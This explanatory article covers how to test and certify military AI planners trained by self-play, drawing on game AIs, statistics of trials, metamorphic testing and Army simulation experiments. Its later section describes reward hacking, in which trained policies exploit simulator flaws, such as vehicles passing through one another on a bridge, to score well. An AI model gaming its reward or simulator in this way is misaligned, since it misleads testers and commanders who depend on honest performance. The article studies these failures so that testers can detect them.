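# Testing and certifying military AI systems whose solutions fall outside human experience

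## What these systems do and how militaries normally test equipment

When a defence organisation tests and certifies a military AI system, it finds out how the system behaves and decides whether its forces may rely on it. Armed forces have long done the same for aircraft, radios and guns, and the process works best when testers know in advance what a good result looks like. They do not know this for some AI systems that learn plans and tactics by playing through simulated conflict millions of times instead of copying people. Such systems can therefore recommend a course of action (a candidate plan for a commander to consider) that appears in no manual and that experienced officers cannot readily judge.

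Such systems are a small part of military AI. Most of the AI that soldiers and staff officers use in 2026 speeds up familiar work, such as searching intelligence or drafting documents. Planning systems that learn by exploration are still mainly in research and trials.

### Learning by trial and error

Much machine learning works from examples with known answers. An image classifier sees thousands of photographs that people have labelled "tank" or "truck", and the training process corrects it whenever it gets a label wrong. Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply a correct answer for each step. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines reinforcement learning by its delayed feedback. Whether a single choice was right becomes clear only at the end of the task, from how well the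 system reached its goal. Training produces a learned policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action.

In self-play, the system's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) gives an unusually simple example. Generals.io is an online war game in which two players raise armies on a grid, see only the ground next to their own, and try to capture each other's base. The program started with a random policy and played batches of games against itself. The winner of each game received +1 and the loser −1, with nothing for territory or style. After each batch, the training process estimated how much better or worse each move had turned out than expected, which is called the move's advantage, A. It then made moves with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely before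 starting the next batch.

Each round of adjustment tries to increase this quantity:

J = average of min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here ρ is the move's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping ρ to a narrow band around 1 (ε sets the width) limits how far one batch can shift the policy. The full objective adds a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice of moves and a term that trains the program to predict who will win. No term measures resemblance to human play, so training favors moves that win games, even ones every expert would reject, over textbook moves that lose.

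The researchers still shaped the training. A player making random moves almost never finds a distant enemy base, so they first placed the two bases two to six cells apart and widened the gap in stages. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program led the public rankings for ten consecutive weeks. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Move 37, AlphaStar and Stratego

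The best-known product of such training is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 was one that most professionals would not have considered. Hill and Blair (2025) recall in *Alien Oracles*, an essay on military command, that Go masters first dismissed the move as a mistake.

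AlphaGo first learned to imitate people from about 30 million moves in human games, then trained by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of training it beat the version that had faced Lee by 100 games to 0. Some of AlphaGo's moves looked strange because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. Commentators took one of its later moves in the same game for a blunder because it seemed to give Lee a chance to recover.

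AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each side sees only part of the map. It trained in a league, a pool of opponents that included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, in a survey of earlier work, that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level. Hill and Blair quote top players who found its strategies "unimaginably unusual".

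Stratego is closer to a military problem because it hides so much information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity is revealed only when it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program they first presented in November 2025 under the title *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. It learned from 163 million games against itself. One network learned to arrange the pieces, another to move them, and a third to guess the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a match, the program sampled plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, simulated how its candidate moves would play out in each, and became more likely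 to choose the moves with the best results.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepNash never reached the level of the top players. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

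The setup of the Niemeijer match matters to anyone who tests such systems, because it gave him the time and motive to hunt for weaknesses. The researchers spread the match over three weeks, told him the program would not adapt to him, and paid him a bonus for each win. DeepNash had earned its record of 42 wins in 50 games against online opponents who did not know they faced a program and so had no reason to look for a flaw they could exploit repeatedly.

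Players noticed that Ataraxos often hid its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and that it tried bluffs people consider too risky. But unfamiliar play can also be weak. When the researchers removed the term that kept the program's search close to its trained network, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it scored without search. The search had found moves that exploited quirks of the program's own network but failed against other opponents.

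Unlike war, games also give the developer a final result and an exact simulator. Commentators could change their minds about move 37 because AlphaGo went on to win the game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games through their simulator, and it matched the live game on every cell of every turn. Nobody has records of 10,000 military campaigns to check a war simulator against. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

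### Three senses of "outside human experience"

People who worry about such recommendations often run together three different properties.

A plan can contradict doctrine, the methods a military teaches as the accepted way to fight. Hill and Blair's human example is Ulysses S. Grant, who in 1863 cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched it between two enemy forces to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman understood the plan but thought it was a bad one and predicted defeat, yet the city fell.

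A plan can also be beyond expert evaluation, meaning that specialists who study it cannot tell whether it is good. Midway through the second AlphaGo game, the program had already calculated that it would probably win, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

Finally, a plan can lie outside tested conditions, meaning that nobody has test data or a validated simulator for the circumstances in which it would run. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, points out that data on events that have not yet happened can come only from simulation, and that training scores mean little for operations unless the training data represent the conditions of use.

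A plan can have some of these properties without the others, as a hypothetical example shows. A brigade has to cross a river and take a town from a smaller force, and planning software recommends how.

Suppose the software advises the brigade to send every unit across the river in the first hour and keep no reserve. This breaks with doctrine, which teaches commanders to hold a reserve, but the plan has neither of the other two properties. The staff can check the reasoning with a map and a table of driving times, which show that no enemy unit can reach the bridge before the whole brigade is across. The army also has plenty of data, because it exercises on this river every summer with the same vehicles.

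In a variant of the plan, the brigade keeps its reserve and follows the manual at every step. The promised advantage now comes from the order and timing of forty small movements and feints over two days, which are supposed to draw the defenders to the wrong bank. No officer can say whether this sequence is better than a thousand others, or whether it works at all. A validated simulator covers the river, the forces and the season, so only expert evaluation has failed.

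If the operation moves to January, when the river has frozen, the software recommends the standard ice crossing from the manual, which officers who have served in the north can judge at a glance. But its developers tested it only in summer, and their simulator has no model of ice, so the test record gives no reason to trust the software's estimate of how long the crossing will take or how many vehicles will get across.

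Each version poses a different problem for the tester. The plan without a reserve mostly needs a commander willing to depart from the manual. With the forty movements, testers can run trials but have no test oracle, which is a means of determining whether an output is right. On the ice, people can judge this one answer but still know nothing about the next. A single recommendation from a planner trained by exploration could pose all of these problems.

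### How militaries test ordinary equipment

Militaries usually test new equipment, such as an artillery gun, in a set sequence. The process starts with requirements for the gun's minimum and maximum range, precision and rate of fire. Developmental testing comes next, while the engineers can still change the design. Government test teams measure the gun and its parts against the requirements and look for defects. The Department of Defense groups the purposes of this stage under four headings: characterising performance, characterising risk, informing the engineers, and informing the officials who manage the purchase. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the gun under realistic conditions to find out whether a unit can do its job with it. Follow-on testing continues after the gun enters service.

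The National Academies credit this sequence and long operational use with giving aircraft crews a broad understanding of how their hardware and software could fail and what to do about it, and trust in the aircraft came from that record of testing and use.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its real purpose. Accreditation is official acceptance for a stated use. All three apply to test tools as well as weapons. For example, engineers verify a simulator of shell flight by confirming that its code computes the equations in its design, and they validate it by comparing its trajectories with those of shells fired on a test range. An official may then accredit it for predicting impact points at certain distances and in certain weather, and for no other use.

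Much of this relies on a performance envelope, the set of conditions within which equipment performs acceptably. An aircraft's envelope might consist of ranges of altitude and speed and a list of permissible weather conditions. Behaviour inside the envelope usually changes smoothly, so testers can measure at selected points and estimate what happens in between. They also know from physics where the exceptions lie, such as near the speed of sound. These assumptions are less reliable for machine learning. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in input can cause sudden, large changes in output, that failures can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions, and that in most cases no theory predicts where.

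*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data by stated criteria. Someone who is usually outside the test organisation then decides whether to field the system, considering the evaluation alongside the military need, the price and the timetable. A system can therefore enter service with known shortcomings because the need is urgent, or be rejected despite passing every test because it costs too much.

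Official guidance for systems that learn by exploration is still limited. The Department of Defense lists electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning in its guidebook. It asks developmental testers to look for reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward or simulator without doing what its developers wanted. But it leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

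### Systems that recommend and systems that act

A decision-support system recommends actions, and a person accepts, changes or rejects them. The US Air Force worked on one in a trial at its Shadow Operations Center in Las Vegas. The aim, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (2025), was to design AI tools to help operators "match effectors", or choose which weapon or other means to use against which target. An acting system carries out its own choices, as the AlphaDogfight agent did when it flew a simulated fighter aircraft.

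When a system acts on its own, a tester has to examine the machine's behaviour, but when it recommends actions, the tester also has to examine how people use its advice. Richard and colleagues treat the operator's reliance on the system as another variable that affects performance. Officers may ignore good advice, or they may approve bad advice without reading it, in which case the damage is the same as if the machine had acted alone. A planner trained by self-play could be either kind of system, because the Department of Defense defines autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one means of performing it.

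### What is in use in 2026

Language models, which produce text and computer code, account for much of the AI in everyday military use. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for these models, has reached 1.5 million users. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

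Armed forces are also adopting agents, programs that use such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, consulting databases and using other software. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command is expanding its use of agents, and that one of its task forces has "mapped out" a whole network-defence team made up of them.

The most prominent project is Agent Network. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War under the Trump administration, unveiled it on June 25, 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners. The work builds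 on software by Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, a newer firm. The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which makes it a recommending system. But the department's list of AI projects gives it a wide scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

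The department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding, but its announcement does not give the criteria. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

None of these announcements describes a planner that learned to fight by exploring simulated war. Researchers have built such planners for land and air operations, but the work remains mainly experimental, and Hill and Blair's claim that advanced AI will propose plans as baffling as Grant's is a forecast based on games. The Department of War is clearly interested, since its list also includes Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technologists to discover "novel ways of fighting", and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation.

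The two families overlap somewhat. Language models learn first from human writing, which ties them to what people have already written, but the Department of Defense points out that their developers may also use reinforcement learning and that the models sometimes show abilities their makers did not expect. Even so, evidence about one family does not always apply to the other. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices with agents in mind, meaning systems that keep memories, choose their own sources and can change in service without a declared update. They excluded classical machine learning. A self-play planner whose learned policy stays fixed after training avoids some of the difficulties they describe. Testers can run the same system through the same scenario a thousand times, but they may still be unable to tell whether any of the resulting plans was good.

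## Scoring a recommendation that no expert can confirm

A tester can score some things about any plan. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes software for testing learned policies, gives the example of a spaceship that starts high up with little fuel. The tester lets the learned policy fly it and checks whether it landed without crashing or running out. That check is the test oracle. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the same arrangement into symbols:

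O(x, π) = TC( exec(x, π) )

A test case x is a starting situation plus a number that fixes every random event in the simulator. Running the learned policy π on x produces a record of everything that happened, and the failure criterion TC assigns that record 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

For the brigade at the river, a tester can easily write TC to check whether any vehicle ran out of fuel. Writing it to check whether the forty movements were a good way to take the town is very hard, because nobody has a list of right answers. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, and Richard and colleagues find no evidence that anyone can yet completely specify correct behaviour for open-ended mission reasoning.

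Testers can wait for the result. According to the Department of Defense, that is when the correctness of a choice in reinforcement learning becomes known. But a result reflects every choice in the sequence, as well as the enemy's choices and luck, so testers struggle to tell a brilliant decision from a bad one that happened to work. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains why the result is a poor guide to any single decision. A mission can fail because the system pursued a sensible goal badly, and the best choice on the available information can still lose. An early choice may matter most, but its effect is hard to detect because so many later choices separate it from the outcome.

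Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress along the way, just as yards gained help to judge a single play in American football. The brigade's testers might count how many defenders have moved to the wrong bank by the first evening. But to choose that measure, they need a theory of how the plan is supposed to work, and they have none for a plan that baffles experts. For example, testers who scored AlphaGo by its lead in points would have marked down some of its good moves.

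### Comparison with people

When testers have no correct answer to compare against, they can check whether the machine does at least as well as a trained person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this method, which it calls human performance standards. Testers turn the existing proficiency standards for human operators into measures for particular tasks and expect the machine to meet or exceed them. The department concedes that relevant standards may not exist, that some need expert interpretation, and that they may be difficult to adapt to "novel or rapidly evolving" capabilities. The department was still developing tools for the method when it published the guidebook. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it is only a precedent for testing a planner that makes recommendations.

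In 2025, the US Air Force compared human operators with software tools in an experiment called DASH-3. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the human operators took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best software tool reached 97 percent, and AI systems produced plans in under a minute.

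The 48 percent should be interpreted with care. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) draws on an interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work. The organisers gave the operators one hour, deliberately put them under stress and set them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background reading, which people forgot under pressure. The company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could process them. A team of specialists working on familiar problems might have set a much higher baseline.

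The experiment supports only the modest claim that, on problems like these and under these conditions, one tool made fewer of the mistakes that graders could recognise. Neither account mentions a tool trained by self-play, so the evidence concerns software that speeds up familiar staff work. The method is less reliable for a planner whose reasoning the graders cannot follow, because "tactically valid" means that people judged the plan valid. Once the planner is right more often than its graders, a disagreement no longer shows who made the mistake.

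A good average can also hide rare disasters. An AI planner could beat the staff on 97 problems out of 100 and, on the other three, propose plans so bad that any lieutenant would reject them. The Department of Defense warns that average performance is often a poor measure of AI-enabled systems, and it expects testers to measure worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

Tests for people also leave out much that examiners can take for granted. Porter and colleagues use the example of a sixteen-year-old's driving test. A short eye examination is enough because the candidate has been getting around by sight for sixteen years, and the examiner can assume that the candidate wants to stay alive. Nobody can assume either thing about a self-driving car. An officer who passes a planning course likewise knows a great deal that the course never tested, such as that soldiers need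 sleep.

Some developers replace the human grader with a language model that applies a written rubric. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, rewording the rubric while keeping its meaning changed these judges' verdicts. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

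### Counting wins against a doctrinal plan

Instead of grading the plan on paper, testers can let it compete. They write a second plan for the same mission by the manual, run each one many times in a simulator against the same enemy, and count the wins. Suppose the doctrinal plan wins half its engagements and the testers want to know whether the software's plan wins 55 percent. They need this many independent trials:

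n = ( 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45) )² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, in either direction. The 0.84 gives the testers an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage if it is real. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance. Smaller advantages take more trials to detect. A plan that wins 60 percent of the time needs only about 190 trials, while one that wins 52.5 percent needs about 3,100. The formula also assumes that the doctrinal plan's 50 percent win rate is known. If the testers have to measure that rate too, they need roughly 1,560 runs of each plan.

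No army can run 780 full practice battles with live troops. A brigade that fought one every day would need more than two years, and both sides would learn as they went, so the trials would not be independent.

In simulation, 780 battles is a small number. *SCEPTER*, a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, searches for "novel and surprising courses of action" and runs scenarios 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time. At the slower speed, a two-day battle takes about 17 seconds, and 780 of them take less than four hours. DARPA gets this speed by simplifying its models, and it plans to send only a few of the best plans to detailed simulators and human reviewers. It also intends to validate the novel plans "against human experience", an awkward standard for plans that are attractive because people would not have thought of them. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a study of tactical planning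 software, found that using reinforcement learning to generate such plans is difficult and probably requires compromises. Training time was prohibitive, but combining reinforcement learning with imitation looked like a promising way to cut it.

Researchers do not always run enough trials, even when trials are easy to run. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites earlier work that simulated an operational vignette 100 times at each setting. A hundred trials would reliably show that a plan beats a known 50 percent win rate only if the plan's true win rate were about 64 percent or higher.

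A large number of outputs can also contain few independent trials. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reports that in the earlier DASH-2 experiment two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. One fault had evidently caused most of the errors, so testers would have been wrong to treat them as independent. Simulated battles have the same problem, because any errors in the simulator affect every run.

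Doctrine can also shape the scoring rule. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that places up to 16 platoons in 14 possible battle areas. It uses search and genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the best placements found so far. To decide who wins each fight, it looks up the two sides' strengths in outcome tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, and it ignores terrain and weather. The planner can therefore find an unusual placement, but it credits that placement only for effects already in the tables.

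*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) goes further, using a simple wargame that scales each side's combat power partly by how well its plan matches doctrine. In such a game, the brigade that kept no reserve would fight at a disadvantage merely because it had departed from doctrine. The paper describes this check as intentionally limited, and it would be a poor test of whether an unorthodox plan works.

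Even with a neutral rule, a count of wins leaves out what happens in the losses. A plan that wins 55 percent of the time and otherwise loses the whole brigade may be worse than one that wins half the time and can always withdraw. Testers can add measures of casualties, time and ammunition, but a system may learn to game any measure it trains on. Porter and colleagues therefore advise using several measures for each part of a task and keeping the exact criteria from the developers.

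### Problems small enough to solve exactly

On a small problem, a computer can work out the right answer, and testers can check whether the planner finds it. For example, a convoy must pass through two valleys. In each, it can take the road or a slower track, but it has time to take the track only once. Its chance of getting through the first valley is 80 percent by road and 90 percent by track. In the second, the chances are 70 percent by road and 95 percent by track.

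The calculation works backward from the second valley. A convoy that has saved the track for that valley gets through it with probability 0.95, and one that has already used the track gets through with probability 0.70. Taking the track first therefore gives an overall probability of 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, and taking the road first gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The road is the correct opening move even though it is more dangerous in the first valley, and the testers know this without asking an expert.

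The general rule has the same form:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),  V(s) = the largest Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the best achievable chance of success from situation s, Q(s, a) is that chance after taking action a there, and P gives the probability of each situation s′ that might follow. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses such exact values as an oracle. A model checking program computes them for every state of a small decision problem, and the testers compare a language model's answers with them. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a model to explain the problem reliably.

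The Swedish planner would suit such a test. Four platoons can occupy 14 areas in 38,416 ways, few enough for a computer to score them all and check whether the search found the best one. With 16 platoons there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Success on the small version is weak evidence about errors that appear only at larger scale, such as a traffic jam that forms only when a whole brigade moves, and a problem with two valleys is too small to test a plan with forty feints.

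### Changing the input in a known way

Testers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. In a metamorphic test, they change the input in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known way. For example, if they rename a brigade's companies and alter nothing else, the system's estimate of the brigade's chance of taking a town should stay the same. Unlike a comparison with an independently built planner, this test requires only one system.

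Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board with no pawns and no castling, turning or mirroring the position does not change who should win, so they turned or mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared the ratings before and after. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

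When two such ratings conflict, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. An earlier study reported similar inconsistencies in Stockfish, another leading chess program. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the study and got the same result under the original conditions, in which Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead. When they used positions from real games and let it search deeper, it became much more consistent. For any given position, the differences disappeared once the search was deep enough. They concluded that metamorphic testing is not yet effective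 at finding faults in Stockfish. Military testers should therefore give a planner the computing time it would have in service and test it on situations it might really face.

Language models do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 pairs of chess positions, each made up of a position and the same position rotated 180 degrees. No model scored the two positions within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6 percent of the pairs, and the models often called the rotated position illegal.

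War has fewer dependable symmetries than chess. Rotating a map 180 degrees moves the sunrise, which matters to a brigade attacking at dawn. An extra tank company should not reduce the chance of victory, provided the planner may leave it behind. If the company has to use the same bridge as everyone else, it might cause a jam, and a lower estimate would be correct. Testers have to establish that a relation holds before they treat a violation as a fault. The tests can also miss consistent errors, because a planner that overrates feints by the same amount on every map will pass them all.

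### Limits that every plan must respect

Even a strange plan must supply its vehicles with fuel and cannot put a unit in two places at once. Checks on such limits are partial oracles, which can show that a plan is bad but not that it is good. For the brigade's forty movements, a program could add up the fuel, compare each arrival with the timetable and confirm that no artillery target is on the list of protected sites.

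Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software in DASH-2 produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff needed 16 minutes for three. Major General Robert Claude said that not all the machine's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. A fuel check would not catch that mistake. Somebody would first have to think of a rule about sensors and weather and write it down, and that is harder to do for a plan that combines equipment in ways nobody has tried. The 97 percent in DASH-3 is weak evidence that developers have solved this problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. According to Henley, organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

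For many limits, testers can only give a probability that a plan will stay within them, because fuel use, for example, depends on wind, detours and enemy fire. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* criticises language-model planners for returning plans without a tested probability of breaking a stated limit. Testers can estimate this probability by simulating the plan repeatedly. If n independent runs produce no breach, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred runs without a breach therefore support a claim that the rate is less than 1 percent, if the simulator models fuel use properly.

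Testers can only partly check whether a recommendation stays within legal limits. A program can compare targets with a list of protected buildings, but whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage is a matter of judgement. Porter and colleagues urge "extreme caution" when testers treat a subjective standard, such as acceptable collateral damage, as if it were a known fact.

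*IFPV* (2026), which describes a system for generating and checking operational plans, warns that a plan may look reasonable under the rules but fail once an adversary reacts.

### Replaying past cases

Testers can also use historical situations whose outcomes are known. They could give an AI planner the information Grant had before Vicksburg in 1863 and see what it recommends. If it recommends Grant's march, they learn that it can find one plan that worked once, perhaps with luck. If it recommends something else, the historical record can't show whether that plan would have worked, because the Confederates never had to respond to it.

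The Swedish planner has a modern version of this difficulty. Schubert and colleagues took the enemy's movements from a 2003 demonstration in which simulated vehicles advanced across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje, without fighting. In their tests, the enemy platoons follow those recorded routes until they are defeated, regardless of how the battles go. A plan that works only because the enemy keeps driving into the same ambush would score well.

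Replay is more useful for finding gross errors, such as a recommendation to cross a bridge that the record shows had already collapsed. Porter and colleagues also suggest collecting new cases during exercises by having a system record what it would have done, while people keep control of the riskier decisions. This yields realistic inputs but does not show how the opposing side would have responded to a plan that nobody carried out.

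### What a proof has and a war plan lacks

In 2026, AI systems produce mathematical proofs that surprise specialists, but the specialists can check whether the proofs are correct. A person or the AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by permitted rules. This works however odd the argument looks, and whether or not a person would have found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but they can usually do that without following the proof.

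A mathematical proof starts from axioms, but a war plan starts from estimates of where the enemy is, how much weight a bridge can bear and how long frightened people will keep fighting, and the enemy is trying to make those estimates wrong. The plan's goal is also inexact. An order to "take the town at acceptable cost" leaves the commander to judge what cost is acceptable, and two commanders may disagree. Even when the goal is precise, planners can usually claim only a probability of success, so a single victory or defeat neither confirms nor refutes the plan. A plan can also go out of date in an afternoon, whereas a correct proof stays correct.

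Some parts of a plan can be proved like a theorem. Given a table of distances and speeds, a program can prove that the whole brigade will be across the river before the nearest enemy unit can reach the bridge. But the proof assumes that the numbers in the table are right. If rain has turned the approach road to mud, the brigade will move more slowly than the speed listed in the table, and it can be late even though the proof is valid.

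## When the system exploits its simulator

A combat simulator contains thousands of numbers, such as the range of a sensor or how many vehicles can cross a bridge in an hour. Some are wrong, and some factors that decide real battles are missing. Officers testing their own plan in a simulator may run into one of these errors by chance, but trial-and-error training systematically steers an AI planner toward them, because any error that makes winning easier also raises its score.

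### How training finds the errors

Suppose developers train a planner for the brigade at the river, and their simulator lets vehicles on the bridge drive through one another. Nobody has noticed, because every plan the developers tried sent the vehicles across at the usual spacing. At the start of training, the policy moves units at random. In a few battles, two companies happen to reach the bridge together, cross in the time one would need, surprise the defenders, and win. These wins are rewarded, so the policy becomes more likely to send the second company early, which leads to more of these crossings and more wins. Eventually it sends the whole brigade onto the bridge at once. At a real river, this would cause a traffic jam within range of enemy artillery.

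The training software worked as designed. It maximised the left side of this equation:

simulated score(π) = real score(π) + error(π)

The real score is the average result the learned policy π would achieve in the actual operation. The error is the simulator's mistake about the situations π leads to. Training uses only the sum, so a point gained from the error counts as much as a point gained from better tactics.

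The simulator error that a system exploits can be crude. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was used to produce software for landing an aircraft safely. It found programs that applied forces too large for the physics simulator to represent. The simulator recorded these forces as zero and gave the programs a perfect score.

This is reward hacking through a flaw in the simulator. The flaw can also be in the reward. The Department of Defense gives a human example, in which an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process may get sloppy work, and many of the forms will be returned.

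The department also calls the reward function the "natural metric" for a system trained by reinforcement learning, because any better metric would make a better reward. That is sensible advice for a developer deciding what to train on, but a tester who uses the reward function as the metric cannot detect reward hacking, because a system that exploits its reward function scores well on it by definition. The tester needs a measure that was not used in training, even if it is cruder.

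### Why past battles cannot validate a new plan

Every simulator has a sim-to-real gap, a difference between a system's results in simulation and its results in the world. According to the Department of Defense, the gap can arise because the simulator leaves out features of the real environment, gets the timing of sensor inputs wrong or fails to reproduce real randomness, and because live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Testers normally measure the gap by giving the simulator the plan from a past exercise or battle and checking whether it predicts roughly what happened.

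Records of past exercises contain only what people chose to do. Suppose the army has records of 40 exercises in which vehicles crossed a river bridge, always 50 metres apart. One simulator models congestion on the bridge, while another lets vehicles drive through one another. At that spacing no vehicle catches up with the one in front, so both simulators predict the same crossing times and match all 40 records equally well. Their predictions differ only when vehicles bunch together, which is what a policy trained in the faulty simulator will make them do. Another 40 exercises at the usual spacing would not help testers choose between the simulators.

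The Department of Defense concedes in a footnote that methods exist for validating a simulator when live data cover only a small part of its range, but that they do not work in regions with no live data where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. A plan that nobody has tried is likely to lead into such a region.

This also complicates accreditation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) sets the general American rules, and the department's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) sets procedures for simulators that are critical to operational and live-fire testing. An official accredits a simulator for a stated use, but with an exploring planner, nobody knows before training ends what the simulator will have to represent. Accreditation for comparing ordinary river crossings would not cover a crossing by the whole brigade at once.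 An official could accredit the simulator for training and then, once the plan is finished, decide separately whether the simulator is good enough to judge it.

### What the military experiments found

The US Army Research Laboratory has published some of the most detailed experiments. Its scenario, Tiger Claw, comes from a course for captains at Fort Benning. A Blue task force has to cross a dry river bed, destroy a Red force and seize ground on the far side so that a division can continue east. In *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) set up the scenario in two simulators. One was the video game StarCraft II. They altered its map and matched each military unit to a unit in the game. The trained AI commander scored slightly better there than a human baseline and took fewer Blue casualties, but the score reflects the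 combat rules of a commercial game.

The other simulator was OpSim, which Cole Engineering Services built to work inside the Army's command software. Tiger Claw lasts five hours, and OpSim can run it 270 times in just under three seconds. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes using OpSim to train a Blue commander for two weeks on a supercomputer, over about a million battles. The reward favored destroying Red units, preserving Blue ones and reaching assigned locations. By 30,000 battles, the learned policy was attacking with helicopters, and by 420,000 it was calling in artillery. By 950,000, it was sending a tank company along a northern route that the human plan did not use, where the company avoided detection and could attack Red's artillery. Over ten evaluation runs, Red lost all its forces and most Blue units stayed fully capable.

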